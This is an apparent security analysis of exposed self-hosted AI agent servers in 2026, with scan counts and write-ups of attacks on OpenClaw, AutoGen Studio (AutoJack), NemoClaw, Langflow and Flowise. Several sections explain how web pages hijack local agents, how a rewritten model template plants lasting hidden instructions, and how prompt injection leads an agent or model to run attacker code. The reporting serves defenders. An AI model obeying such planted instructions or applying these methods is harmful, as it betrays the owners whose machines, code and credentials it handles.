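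The split remains, although the software now makes the choice differently. By May, the program was detecting containers and setting its listening address accordingly, according to a release note for OpenClaw 2026.5.10-beta.5. The current documentation keeps this exception for containers, but the gateway now won't start on any address except loopback unless a login is configured. According to the code review, the oldest versions may have been more permissive, and SecurityScorecard found that 78 percent of exposed installations still carried the software's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot.

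Sources also disagree about the login. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that authentication was off by default until late January 2026. According to documentation from the Clawdbot period, the setup wizard created a token by default, even for a gateway on loopback. Both can be true, since an owner who skipped the wizard could have a gateway with no token. According to the review, the developers chose not to require a login for loopback connections because they trusted the local machine. Adding a reverse proxy to such a gateway would have opened it to everyone. This explains O'Reilly's wide-open panels better than a default of 0.0.0.0 does.

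### Why the OpenClaw counts disagree

Several organisations have tried to count exposed OpenClaw installations. Straiker, an AI security company, searched Shodan and a similar service, ZoomEye. SecurityScorecard ran its own scan, and its count in news coverage rose from over 40,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*) to over 135,000 (*More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*). CertiK, a security company, reviewed the software in its *OpenClaw Security Report* (2026). The latest figure comes from Censys, a company that scans the public internet, and appears in ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), a summary of a story on the news site Axios.

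| Source | Date in 2026 | Result | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modat | January 26–28 | 635 | Control panels that loaded over the web |
| Straiker | Early in the year | 4,211 on Shodan, 333 on ZoomEye | Pages with the software's icon or identifying text |
| SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | February | 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses | Matches by icon, certificate and domain name |
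| SecurityScorecard, in HEAL Security | February | 42,900 addresses in 82 countries | Addresses with a control panel |
| SecurityScorecard, in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances* | February | Over 135,000 | Instances |
| CertiK | Data up to March 18 | Over 135,000 in 82 countries | Instances, with no scan described |
| Censys, in ClawBeat | July | Over 54,000 | Control panels |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether a scan counts addresses or instances. One address can host several instances, and SecurityScorecard's first figures give about 1.4 instances per address. If its later figures of 42,900 addresses and 135,000 instances describe the same moment, the ratio had risen to more than 3. The number of addresses had grown by half, while the number of instances had more than tripled. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* quotes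 Jeremy Turner, who leads the company's threat research, attributing the growth to new users. But the jump came within about a week of the first report, so new users alone probably don't explain it. The scan was probably still finding older installations, and may have counted some servers under more than one name.

CertiK's total and its count of 82 countries match the figures SecurityScorecard reached a month earlier. CertiK most likely took its total from SecurityScorecard, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

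The counts depend just as much on the search method. Straiker's ZoomEye search matched either the icon or the identifying text, while its Shodan search matched only the text. The ZoomEye search was broader but returned less than a tenth as many results, so the two services must have indexed very different parts of the internet. Decoys, which are servers set up to attract and record attackers, can also inflate a count. Modat identified one among its panels.

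The most useful counts of machines with a panel open to the internet are 42,900 in February and 54,000 in July. They come from separate companies and measure roughly the same thing. The 135,000 figure is poor evidence that that many people had exposed their agents.

### Reachable, without a login, exploitable

A panel is reachable if a stranger can load its page in a browser. It has no login if the gateway then accepts commands from that stranger, who can take control without exploiting a software flaw. An installation is exploitable if it has a flaw that the attacker is able to use. Most of the OpenClaw counts measure only how many panels are reachable.

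Modat found 1,487 hosts that announced the software through multicast DNS, a system that helps devices on a local network find each other. The announcements revealed details such as host names and file paths, but only 88 of the hosts, about 6 percent, had a panel that loaded. Modat also found web servers that publicly listed their files, including identity keys for Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp. Anyone who copied those keys could impersonate the agent without opening its panel.

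SecurityScorecard labelled 15,200 of its 42,900 addresses, or 35.4 percent, vulnerable to remote code execution. HEAL Security links three flaws to this label, all fixed in version 2026.1.29. The first requires the owner to click a malicious link, and can be used to attack even a panel that only the owner's computer can reach. The second is in the Mac application and depends on a malicious project path. The third lets an agent break out of its container. As described, none of them lets a stranger take over a panel with a working login simply by connecting to it. The label therefore seems to mean only that an installation was running an old version, which is still a good reason to update.

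The company's earlier figures are harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE reported 12,812 vulnerable instances and said that 63 percent of deployments were exploitable. But 12,812 is 32 percent of the 40,214 instances and 45 percent of the 28,663 addresses, so the 63 percent figure must use some other definition. The number of instances linked to earlier breaches also rose from 549 in the first reports to 53,300 in HEAL Security's, an increase so large that it probably reflects a looser standard for a match. Cloud providers reassign addresses between customers, so a breach recorded for an address may have nothing to do with the agent now running there.

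Turning on authentication did not fully protect a panel either. OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone read part of the panel's configuration without a valid token. Version 2026.4.22 fixed it.

Attackers were looking for reachable panels. In January, Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy gateway on OpenClaw's usual port, and it received the first probes within minutes. Within hours, attackers were trying exploits written for Clawdbot's own protocol. Even a panel exposed for one afternoon of testing is likely to be found.

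### Intruder's scan of AI servers

The security company Intruder tested directly for missing logins across a wider range of software. According to Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, its researchers chose targets from certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates websites use for encrypted connections. They picked names beginning with terms such as "ai" and "llm", and names associated with popular self-hosted AI programs. This gave them just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services.

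More than 5,200 of the services were Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. The researchers sent the word "Hello" to servers that listed a model, and 1,652 gave access without a login. Intruder also counted open installations of Flowise, Langflow and the chat interface Open WebUI.

| Program | Exposed to the internet | Without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | 32% |
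| Langflow | Over 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | Over 2,650 | 92 | 3.5% |
| Open WebUI | Over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

The totals are rounded down, so the true shares are slightly lower. Marr gives 31 percent for Ollama. The wide range suggests that the choice of program makes a large difference, since owners of all four are similarly tempted to skip security steps. Marr reports that many AI projects have no authentication when first installed and log the first visitor straight into an account with full control. Others came with passwords written into their setup examples.

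An open Ollama server is usually less dangerous than an open workflow builder. Marr notes that Ollama does not store messages, so a visitor cannot simply read old conversations, but they can use the owner's computing power. Of the models Intruder identified, 518 passed requests on to well-known commercial models, which strangers could then use at the owner's expense.

The Flowise installations revealed far more. One exposed the entire logic of a company's chatbot service, including the instructions for each customer's bot, and listed the stored credentials. Flowise hid the credentials' values, but Marr points out that an attacker could still have used the connected tools, because Flowise would supply the credentials. Another had tools for writing files and running code that a visitor could probably have used to take control of the server. Open installations turned up in government, marketing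 and finance. Marr names n8n among the platforms found open but gives no count.

These proportions describe only the servers that Intruder selected and cannot be projected onto the whole internet. A random sample of 5,200 Ollama servers would have a margin of error of only about 1.3 percentage points either way, but the servers here did not all have the same chance of selection. Servers that people reach by numerical address, with no domain name, would normally be missing from the logs, as would servers with unrelated names. The bias could go in either direction. Someone who has set up a domain and a certificate may also have set up a login, but a name such as "ai" may be more common among hurried company experiments.

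Marr compares Intruder's 31 percent with the 18 percent that Cisco found in September 2025 and concludes that the problem is growing. Unless the two companies selected servers in the same way, the difference may come partly from their samples.

### The count from July 2026

Censys (2026) published a more recent count on October 14. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reports that Censys scans all public IPv4 addresses, so its results do not depend on what owners call their servers. In July 2026, Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software, up 63 percent from 164,088 in October 2025. Sabin (2026) reported the same rise in the Axios story *Companies are building with AI*. According to ClawBeat's summary of that story, the count covered 44 products.

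OpenClaw alone could account for about half of the total increase of about 104,000 servers. The project did not exist in October 2025, and by July it had more than 54,000 exposed panels. Much of the growth therefore reflects the arrival of one very popular program and does not show that owners in general had become more careless.

n8n was the most exposed product, on 113,926 servers. Some of these are reachable on purpose, because n8n can start a workflow when an outside service sends it a message. Censys could read the version on 89 percent of them, and 76 percent of those were running a release with at least one critical flaw. That works out at about 77,000 servers.

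This is stronger evidence of danger than a count of open ports, because it shows that tens of thousands of owners had not installed important fixes. It does not show that a stranger could break into all 77,000, since a version number does not indicate whether an attacker would first need an account. Censys cautions that exposure alone does not prove a system is vulnerable or compromised.

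## Web pages that reach an agent running on the user's own computer

A gateway that listens only on loopback does not appear in internet scans, but other programs on the same machine can still connect to it. One of those programs is usually a web browser, which runs code from the sites the user visits. If a script on a web page can open a connection to 127.0.0.1, the gateway receives the request from its owner's own computer, regardless of who wrote the script. Researchers used this route against OpenClaw twice in early 2026. In June and August they showed similar attacks on AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft tool for building agents, and on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw in a sandbox.

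### What a browser lets a page do

Browsers use the same-origin policy to protect websites from each other. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. Under the policy, a script from one origin normally cannot read data from another unless the other server permits it, so a malicious page cannot read webmail open in another tab.

WebSockets are an exception. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time, and OpenClaw's gateway uses WebSockets for all its clients. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, a technical paper from the company Oasis Security, explains that a page may open a WebSocket to any address the browser can reach, including loopback. The server, not the browser, must refuse unwanted connections. To make this possible, the browser attaches an Origin header, which names the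 site the script came from and which the script cannot alter. The server can compare this header with a list of permitted origins and reject connections from other sites' pages. Without this origin check, any page the owner visits can exchange messages with the server much as a local program would.

Browser makers have begun to restrict such connections, but the restrictions were incomplete when Luz wrote in February 2026. Chrome and Edge asked for permission before a public page sent ordinary requests to local addresses, but not before it opened a WebSocket. Firefox's prompt covered WebSockets, but by default only for people who had chosen strict tracking protection. Safari blocked the connection because it does not let an encrypted page open an unencrypted WebSocket, even to loopback.

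### CVE-2026-25253: a link that gave away the gateway's token

OpenClaw's control panel runs in the browser and connects to a gateway. Early versions accepted the gateway's address from the link that opened the panel. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by depthfirst, the security company whose software flagged the flaw, traces it to three steps. The panel saved the address from the link, connected to it immediately, and sent the stored token as part of connecting. Each step is harmless by itself, but together they meant that a link containing the address of an attacker's server made the panel send its token to that server. The owner only had to click the link, or visit a page that opened it, in a browser where they had already logged in to the panel.

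If the gateway was open to the internet, the attacker could now log in to it from anywhere. Most owners ran it on loopback, where outsiders could not connect to it directly. However, depthfirst's researcher found that the gateway had no origin check, so the malicious page could connect to it from inside the owner's browser and log in with the token it had just obtained. GitHub's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026) reproduces the project's advisory, which confirms that listening only on loopback did not prevent the attack.

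The token carried the operator.admin and operator.approvals permissions, so the attacker could turn off the approval prompts, switch command execution from the container to the host, and run any command there without finding a flaw in the sandbox. According to depthfirst, the whole sequence took milliseconds.

Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw by making the panel ask for confirmation before it connects to a new gateway address. Owners who suspect that their token leaked also need to replace it. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the release to January 30 and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8. The score would have been 9.8 if the attack had not needed the owner to click or visit something. depthfirst lists versions up to 2026.1.24-1 as vulnerable, but GitHub's entry and the US government's record, NIST's *CVE-2026-25253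 Detail* (2026), include all versions before 2026.1.29. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) credits André Baptista and Mav Levin with the discovery.

OpenClaw's developers later fixed two other places where the program accepted a gateway address from an unreliable source. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) describes how a tool call could set the address OpenClaw connected to, and links to version 2026.2.14 for the fix. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) reported that OpenClaw could send gateway credentials to a loopback address supplied by the model. A confirmation prompt in the control panel has no effect on either path. An attacker could try to exploit both through prompt injection, but the July flaw would also require a program listening on the owner's machine to collect the credentials.

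### Guessing the password from an ordinary web page

Oasis Security published another attack on local gateways on February 26, 2026. Its *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes a developer running OpenClaw on a laptop, where it listens on loopback and is protected by a password. When the developer visits a malicious website, a script on the site connects to the gateway, guesses the password and registers itself as an approved device. The attack does not depend on a stolen token or a specially made link.

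By this time the gateway checked the Origin header, but only for clients that identified themselves as the control panel or a web chat when they connected. The developers had considered the check unnecessary for the command line and the phone and desktop apps, which do not run in a browser. But each client supplies its own label, so a script on a web page could claim to be the command line and skip the check.

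The gateway's limit on password guesses had a similar gap. It normally allows ten attempts a minute and locks a client out for five minutes if it makes more. Loopback connections were exempt, and the gateway did not record their failed attempts. In Luz's tests, a browser script made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try a list of 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute. At ten guesses a minute, the same list would take almost 17 hours, and the owner would have to keep the page open the whole time.

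Once the script had the password, it still needed a paired device, but the gateway let local connections pair without the owner's approval. Both this exemption and the one for password guesses relied on the connection's network address. Luz points out that a script in the owner's browser and a command-line program in the owner's terminal connect from the same address.

The resulting session had full administrative permissions. The attacker could, for example, schedule a job that kept running after the owner closed the page. The gateway removed passwords and keys from the configuration before showing it, so the attacker could see which services the owner had connected but not the credentials. The attacker could still ask the agent to look for credentials elsewhere, such as in the owner's Slack history.

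Oasis says that any website could take over a developer's agent. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the problem "serious, but conditional", because the owner had to be using a guessable password instead of a token. The maintainers are right that this limited how many people were at risk. OpenClaw's setup wizard already created a long random token for most owners, and 300 guesses a second are far too few to find one. Even a password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, which would take some 22 years to try at that rate. But many people choose passwords that appear on lists of common passwords, and for them Oasis's description is accurate. An owner who had set no login was probably worse off, since the script would not have needed to guess anything.

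The severity ratings reflect the same disagreement. According to Oasis, the OpenClaw team classified the flaw as high severity, while the published advisory rates it moderate, with scores of 7.5 under CVSS 3.1 and 5.7 under CVSS 4.0. NIST lists the flaw under its own number in *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), so a scanner that reports only CVE-2026-25253 has not tested for it.

The team produced a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. The gateway now checks the origin of clients that connect directly from a browser, regardless of the client type they declare. It counts their failed password attempts even on loopback, and it no longer silently pairs browser clients other than the control panel. The command line is exempt from these restrictions because it does not send the Origin header that a browser adds.

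OpenClaw also left open a relay that let programs control the owner's browser. Like the gateway, the relay used a WebSocket on loopback, and it required no login. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026), an attacker who connected to it could steal session cookies, which keep people logged in to websites, and run scripts in other tabs.

### AutoJack: the agent opens the page

An agent with a browser can visit a malicious page without its owner seeing it. On June 18, 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack of this kind on AutoGen Studio and named it AutoJack. Developers use AutoGen Studio to assemble and test agents built on AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for multi-agent systems. Microsoft's documentation describes AutoGen Studio as a research prototype, not production software.

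AutoGen Studio can start MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. A development version accepted requests over a local WebSocket to start one. Each request included the command to run, and AutoGen Studio ran it without checking that the program was an MCP server. The login check skipped all MCP addresses because the developers expected the WebSocket code to check logins, but that code didn't. Turning on a login therefore protected the rest of the interface but not this connection.

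The researchers built an agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a page they had prepared. When the agent's browser loaded the page, a script on it connected to AutoGen Studio, which then opened the Windows calculator on the developer's desktop. An attacker could have started any other program under the developer's account, and could have led the agent to the page with a link in a comment on a news site or with prompt injection. Once the page loads, the script can carry out the attack regardless of what the model does. Microsoft acknowledges that its prompt injection filter might catch the text that sends an agent to the page but would not stop the script.

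AutoGen Studio had an origin check that accepted only pages from the local machine. Microsoft says the check failed because anything a browser loads on the developer's machine "inherits the localhost identity". This is hard to reconcile with how browsers normally work. The Origin header identifies the site a page came from, whichever computer displays it, so a page from an outside site should have failed the check. Microsoft ran the demonstration on a single workstation, so the test page may have had a local address. If so, the check might have stopped a page from the open internet. It would not have stopped an agent that runs its own code, because a program outside a browser can set the Origin header to any value.

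Few people were exposed. Microsoft says that the vulnerable code never appeared in a release on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. But The Hacker News (2026) downloaded the packages and found the code in two test releases, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, both still available. Python's installer installs test releases only if the user asks for them, and the standard version, 0.4.2.2, does not contain the vulnerable connection. Microsoft reported no attacks.

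The developers fixed the source code on GitHub in commit b047730, but had not published a repaired package on PyPI when The Hacker News reported on the flaw in June. The fixed version of AutoGen Studio stores the command on the server under a one-time identifier, so a client can no longer supply its own command when it opens the WebSocket. MCP addresses also now go through the normal login, but this doesn't protect developers who leave the login set to "none".

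Microsoft expects similar flaws in other agent software because developers often run a powerful local service and a browsing agent on the same machine. It calls the agent a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using authority the outsider lacks.

### NemoClaw: lasting instructions inside the local model

NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run OpenClaw. It places the agent in a sandbox called OpenShell, which restricts the agent's access to files, the network and other programs. The owner can run the language model locally with Ollama. On August 25, *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) showed how a web page could alter that model.

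The flaw, CVE-2026-65105, came from how NemoClaw connected the sandbox to the model. The sandbox runs in a container and cannot reach a server that listens only on the host's loopback address, so NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0. The installer still reported to the owner that Ollama was running on "localhost". An early version of NVIDIA's documentation page *Use a Local Inference Server* instructed Linux users who had started Ollama themselves to apply the same setting.

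Ollama has no login. It relies on two checks to keep web pages out, and both use headers that the browser supplies. The first accepts a request if its Origin header is on a list or matches the Host header, which names the server the browser is trying to reach. The second requires the Host header to contain a recognised local name. Ollama skips this second check when it listens on anything other than loopback, presumably because other machines may then legitimately reach it under other names.

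The remaining check cannot stop DNS rebinding. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a host name into a numerical address, and whoever owns the name decides which address it points to. An attacker's name can point to the attacker's server when the victim opens the page, and to 127.0.0.1 a moment later. The browser applies the same-origin policy to the name, not the address, so it sends the page's next requests to Ollama as if they were going back to the same site. Origin and Host both contain the attacker's name, so they match and Ollama accepts the request.

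Ollama had been vulnerable to DNS rebinding before. Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, reported a flaw of this kind that gave attackers access to Ollama's programming interface, and version 0.1.29 fixed it. Itach and Luz describe the Host check as a defence designed specifically for this attack, but NemoClaw's choice of address disabled the check.

A page with access to Ollama could run the model at the owner's expense, delete models, or read the computer's name. The researchers considered it more serious that a page could change the model's behaviour. They first tried storing a hidden system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, but OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the stored one. They then changed the model's template, which Ollama uses to turn a list of messages into the single text the model reads. The changed template added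 an instruction to whatever system prompt the agent sent.

Starting a new conversation does not remove the instruction, because the template is stored with the model. Every other program that uses the model also receives the instruction. The model keeps its name and apparent size, and OpenClaw has no access to the final text, so an owner would have to inspect the template to notice the change. Updating NemoClaw probably does not restore the original template.

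In the demonstration, the researchers sent the agent the same prompt before and after the attack, and the second answer contained a marker they had planted. They argue that an attacker could also make the agent write insecure code, leave security problems unreported or send files to an outside server. The marker shows that the model received and followed the instruction, but not how reliably a model would follow a harmful one over weeks of work. The sandbox would still limit the damage on the owner's machine, but not what the agent could do with a company's code or cloud accounts that it had permission to use.

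Other devices on the same network could connect to Ollama directly, without a web page or DNS rebinding. NVIDIA's severity score of 8.1 fits a direct attack better than the one the researchers demonstrated. According to the copy of the record in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), the score is for an attack from a neighbouring network that requires no action by the owner. It is also based on no loss of integrity, meaning that the attacker cannot alter anything, although the researchers had rewritten the model's template. Counting a serious loss of integrity would raise the score to 8.8. *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by the security company NSFOCUS, found no reports of real attacks at the time of disclosure.

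It is not entirely clear which version contains the fix. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) notes that NVIDIA lists version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed, and advises administrators to check their copy for change f06796ff3. In a later version of the documentation, NVIDIA describes a safer arrangement in which Ollama stays on loopback and a proxy that requires a random token forwards requests from the sandbox. But when NemoClaw runs inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux, it can still set Ollama to listen on 0.0.0.0 without the proxy. That configuration appears to have the same weakness, even though NVIDIA's notice mentions only Linux.

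### Which defences would have stopped which attack

No single measure would have blocked all four attacks.

| Defence | OpenClaw link (CVE-2026-25253) | OpenClaw password guessing | AutoJack | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin check on every browser connection | Only the use of the token against a loopback gateway | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| Login required on loopback | No, the attacker had the token | Only with a secret that is hard to guess | Yes | Yes |
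| Limit on login attempts | No | Yes, except for the commonest passwords | No | No |
| Agent's browser kept apart from the control service | No | No | Yes | No |

An origin check takes little effort to add and works well against ordinary web pages, if the server applies it to every connection with an Origin header and does not let clients exempt themselves. The check needs a fixed list of permitted origins. Ollama's rule that the Origin and Host headers should match was not enough, because an attacker who controls the host name controls both headers. Checking that the Host header contains an expected name would have stopped the attack on NemoClaw.

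A login also protects against other devices on the network and agents that run their own code. For a local service, the software can generate a long random token and give it to the programs that need it, so the owner has nothing to remember. The main weakness, as CVE-2026-25253 shows, is that a program holding the token may send it to the wrong place. Version 2026.1.29 addressed this with a confirmation prompt, although an owner may still approve an unfamiliar address without thinking. A stolen token would have done less damage if turning off the sandbox had required a separate confirmation on the machine itself.

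Keeping the agent's browser apart from the control service helps only when the agent visits the page. In the other three attacks, the owner's everyday browser sent the request. Microsoft suggests running the browsing agent under a different user account, in a container or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container or virtual machine normally has its own loopback address, but user accounts on one computer normally share one, so a different account would not have stopped the agent's browser from connecting to AutoGen Studio.

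An agent in a container still has to reach the services it uses, so NemoClaw's developers opened Ollama to the whole network. NVIDIA's *Choose a Local Inference Server* describes a narrower solution for vLLM, another program for running models. The server listens only on loopback and on a private address that connects it to the sandbox, and it requires a key on both.

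## Langflow: code execution without a login, and the theft of stored keys

Attackers who broke into Langflow servers usually needed nothing from the owner, because the server ran Python code sent by anyone who could reach it. The attacks on local agents, by contrast, depended on a browser opening a malicious page. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a VulnCheck study by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, lists 12 Langflow flaws that attackers have used, 11 of them since January 2026. Attackers began using a thirteenth on August 30. At least eight of the 13 let attackers run their own code on the server.

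### Why a visual builder has to run code

Each box on Langflow's canvas is a component, a short piece of Python that does one job, such as searching a set of documents or sending a question to a model. Users can change a component's code or write a new component. When someone runs the workflow, the server executes the components in order and passes the results from one to the next. Anyone who can edit a workflow can therefore run any Python code on the server, with the permissions of the operating-system account that runs Langflow.

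This makes the login unusually important, though it is no more a flaw in itself than OpenClaw's ability to run commands for its owner. In most web applications, an intruder who gets past the login can read or change the application's data, but needs a second flaw to run commands on the machine. In Langflow, if the developers forget the login check on a single web address that processes component code, a stranger can run commands right away.

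A flaw that lets someone without an account take over a Langflow server has a CVSS 3.1 severity score of 9.8, but the score drops to 8.8 if the attacker needs even a limited account.

### CVE-2025-3248: a code check that ran the code

Langflow checks a component's code for mistakes when a user edits it. The check also executed the definitions in the code, although a program can find many Python errors by analysing the code's structure without running it. Python evaluates parts of a definition immediately, so the check could run an attacker's commands. Versions before 1.3.0 offered this check at a URL that required no login.

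According to *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the scanning company Intruder's page on the flaw, the CVE record came out on April 7, 2025. VulnCheck recorded attacks by April 12. On May 5 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, with a May 26 deadline for fixing it.

VulnCheck classified the flaw as missing authentication, which can be fixed by requiring a login to use the check. The US National Vulnerability Database classified it as code injection, which can be fixed by stopping the check from running what users submit. Both classifications are correct. Version 1.3.0 added the login, but the check could still run code.

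Attackers kept using the flaw long after the fix. Cybersecurity Help's *Critical Langflow bug exploited to deploy Flodrix botnet malware* describes a campaign, found by the security company Trend Micro, that added Langflow servers to a network of hijacked machines. TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security brand, ran decoy Langflow servers from May 2025 to July 2026 and captured 1,180 attempts on the code check, or two to three a day. In September 2026, 17 months after the fix was released in version 1.3.0, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reported 3,968 attempts to use the flaw in a single week. In a post reproduced by Intruder, GreyNoise described these attempts as part of ordinary mass scanning.

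### The flaws that followed

The table shows when VulnCheck and CISA each listed some of the later flaws as exploited. The dates come from Reiter and colleagues, except the one for CVE-2026-0768, which is the date of VulnCheck's first detections.

| Flaw | Weakness | VulnCheck | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code check without a login | April 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Faulty origin check | January 23, 2026 | May 21, 2026 |
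| CVE-2026-0770 | Use of code from an untrusted source | February 14, 2026 | July 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection | March 19, 2026 | March 25, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | Uploads that can write outside their folder | June 8, 2026 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-0769 | Input evaluated as code | June 24, 2026 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login combined with code injection | August 4, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |
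| CVE-2026-33497 | Downloads that can read outside their folder | August 11, 2026 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Unchecked input run as code | August 30, 2026 | Not listed |

CISA's catalogue was a poor guide to what owners needed to fix. CISA took 118 days longer than VulnCheck to list CVE-2025-34291 and 157 days longer to list CVE-2026-0770. By October 30, 2026, its catalogue contained only six of the 13 exploited flaws.

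A researcher who posts as BRuteLogic pointed out that in CVE-2026-33017, user input reached the same code-running function as in CVE-2025-3248, but through a different address. The researcher recommended searching a program for every use of the dangerous function, not just the one in the latest advisory.

*Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a similar flaw, CVE-2026-0768, as a failure to validate input that lets an attacker run Python as root. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) confirms that the attacker needs no login. VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 50 attacks within a few hours on August 30 and 360 by the next day. All the attacks up to then hit decoys in the United Kingdom, and most came from Russian addresses, so a single group may have been responsible.

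CVE-2026-33497 can give an attacker a way to log in, though it does not itself run code. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) explains that the URL for downloading profile pictures would return any file Langflow could open. One of these files holds the secret key Langflow uses to sign login tokens, so an attacker who obtains it can forge a token and log in as a legitimate user. CrowdSec, a company that pools reports of attacks, saw 275 IP addresses trying to exploit the flaw between August 19 and 31.

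Version 1.7.1 fixed the download flaw, and version 1.9.0 added further protection to the same address. Upgrading does not change a key that an attacker has already copied, so CrowdSec also tells owners to replace the key.

### Automatic login

Langflow has a setting, LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN, that logs every visitor in without a password as a superuser, an account with full control. This saves time for someone trying the program on a laptop. According to a comment in the source code, the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments", but it was on by default up to version 1.12.8.

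Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) describes CVE-2026-9198, a chain of weaknesses that allows remote code execution on a public Langflow server. The server automatically logs a stranger in as a superuser, and the stranger uses that session to submit code. Working exploits were already public, and attackers were using the flaw.

Automatic login also makes other flaws worse than their scores suggest. CVE-2026-5027, for example, let a user run code by uploading a file outside the intended folder. It scores 8.8, probably because it normally requires an account. With automatic login on, an attacker would not need an account, so the flaw is in practice a 9.8. Reiter and colleagues set up a decoy server with automatic login on, and an attacker got in through this flaw.

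Few of the exposed Langflow servers in Intruder's scan were open without a login, so most owners who put the program online had apparently turned off the default setting that allows this. Their servers were still vulnerable to flaws such as CVE-2025-3248 and CVE-2026-0768, which do not depend on that setting.

### The two critical flaws fixed in version 1.13.0

IBM, which owns Langflow, published a bulletin on four more flaws on October 28, 2026. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) covered the bulletin on November 2. Two of the flaws have a severity score of 9.8 and can be exploited without an account. CVE-2026-93680 is an authentication bypass, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code. Both affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and only version 1.13.0 fixes them.

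This time the route was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which Langflow can offer its workflows as tools to other AI applications. Those applications first request a list of the server's tools. IBM describes one of the flaws as remote code execution through this listing step. This flaw is most likely CVE-2026-110186. IBM calls another "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control", meaning an earlier fix left part of the problem in place. IBM does not say whether turning off automatic login protects a server.

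Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing and attacking systems, includes a module for the authentication bypass. The module connects without credentials and lists the server's tools, but does not run any code. Its author tested it with automatic login on and says versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 are affected, a narrower range than IBM's.

CISA had not listed either flaw as exploited by October 30. That is weak reassurance, given how late some of the earlier entries were.

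The developers released versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on October 22. Version 1.12.8 still had both critical flaws, so owners who chose it to avoid a larger upgrade remained vulnerable. IBM offers no workaround. Version 1.13.0 turns automatic login off by default, so owners who relied on it have to set up an account with a password before they upgrade. Langflow's documentation warns users who get locked out not to reinstall the program, because this can permanently delete their workflows.

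Version 1.13.0 is also the sensible choice for anyone worried about CVE-2026-0768 or CVE-2026-9198. The reports of attacks on those two flaws do not list a fixed version, but every earlier release back to 1.0.0 has the newer critical flaws.

### Why the same kind of flaw returned

Langflow's design explains much of the repetition. The program has to run component code, and it handles that code when a user checks it, runs a workflow or shares one with other applications. The developers had to add a login check to each of these routes, and an attacker needed only one they had missed. Requiring a login for the code check in version 1.3.0 did not protect the other routes to the same function. Similarly, OpenClaw's developers fixed one route to a sensitive function in device pairing and left others open.

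Langflow also has features meant for outsiders. Reiter and colleagues point out that an owner can publish a "playground", where visitors use a workflow without installing Langflow or holding a key. Putting the whole server behind a login would break such features, so the developers have to decide what a stranger may do at each address.

Part of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws, since a more popular program attracts more researchers as well as more attackers. Langflow had over 70,000 GitHub stars at the time of the Flodrix attacks, according to Cybersecurity Help, and Reiter and colleagues give 153,000. On October 29 alone, IBM published CVE records for 29 other Langflow flaws, which looks more like the result of a systematic search than of a sudden decline in code quality.

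More scrutiny can explain the rise in reports, but not why so many of the reported flaws let strangers run Python on the server. Running components in an isolated process that cannot reach the server's files and stored keys would be a more lasting fix than adding another login check, because the next missing check would do much less damage. Isolation is harder to build, however, because many components need a key to work.

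### Flowise: when the model writes the code

In Flowise, a similar workflow builder, an attacker could run code by getting a language model to write it, a flaw listed as CVE-2026-70477. Flowise's CSV agent answers questions about tables of data by having a model write a short Python program, which Flowise then runs. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) describes how an attacker could write text that made the model produce a harmful program.

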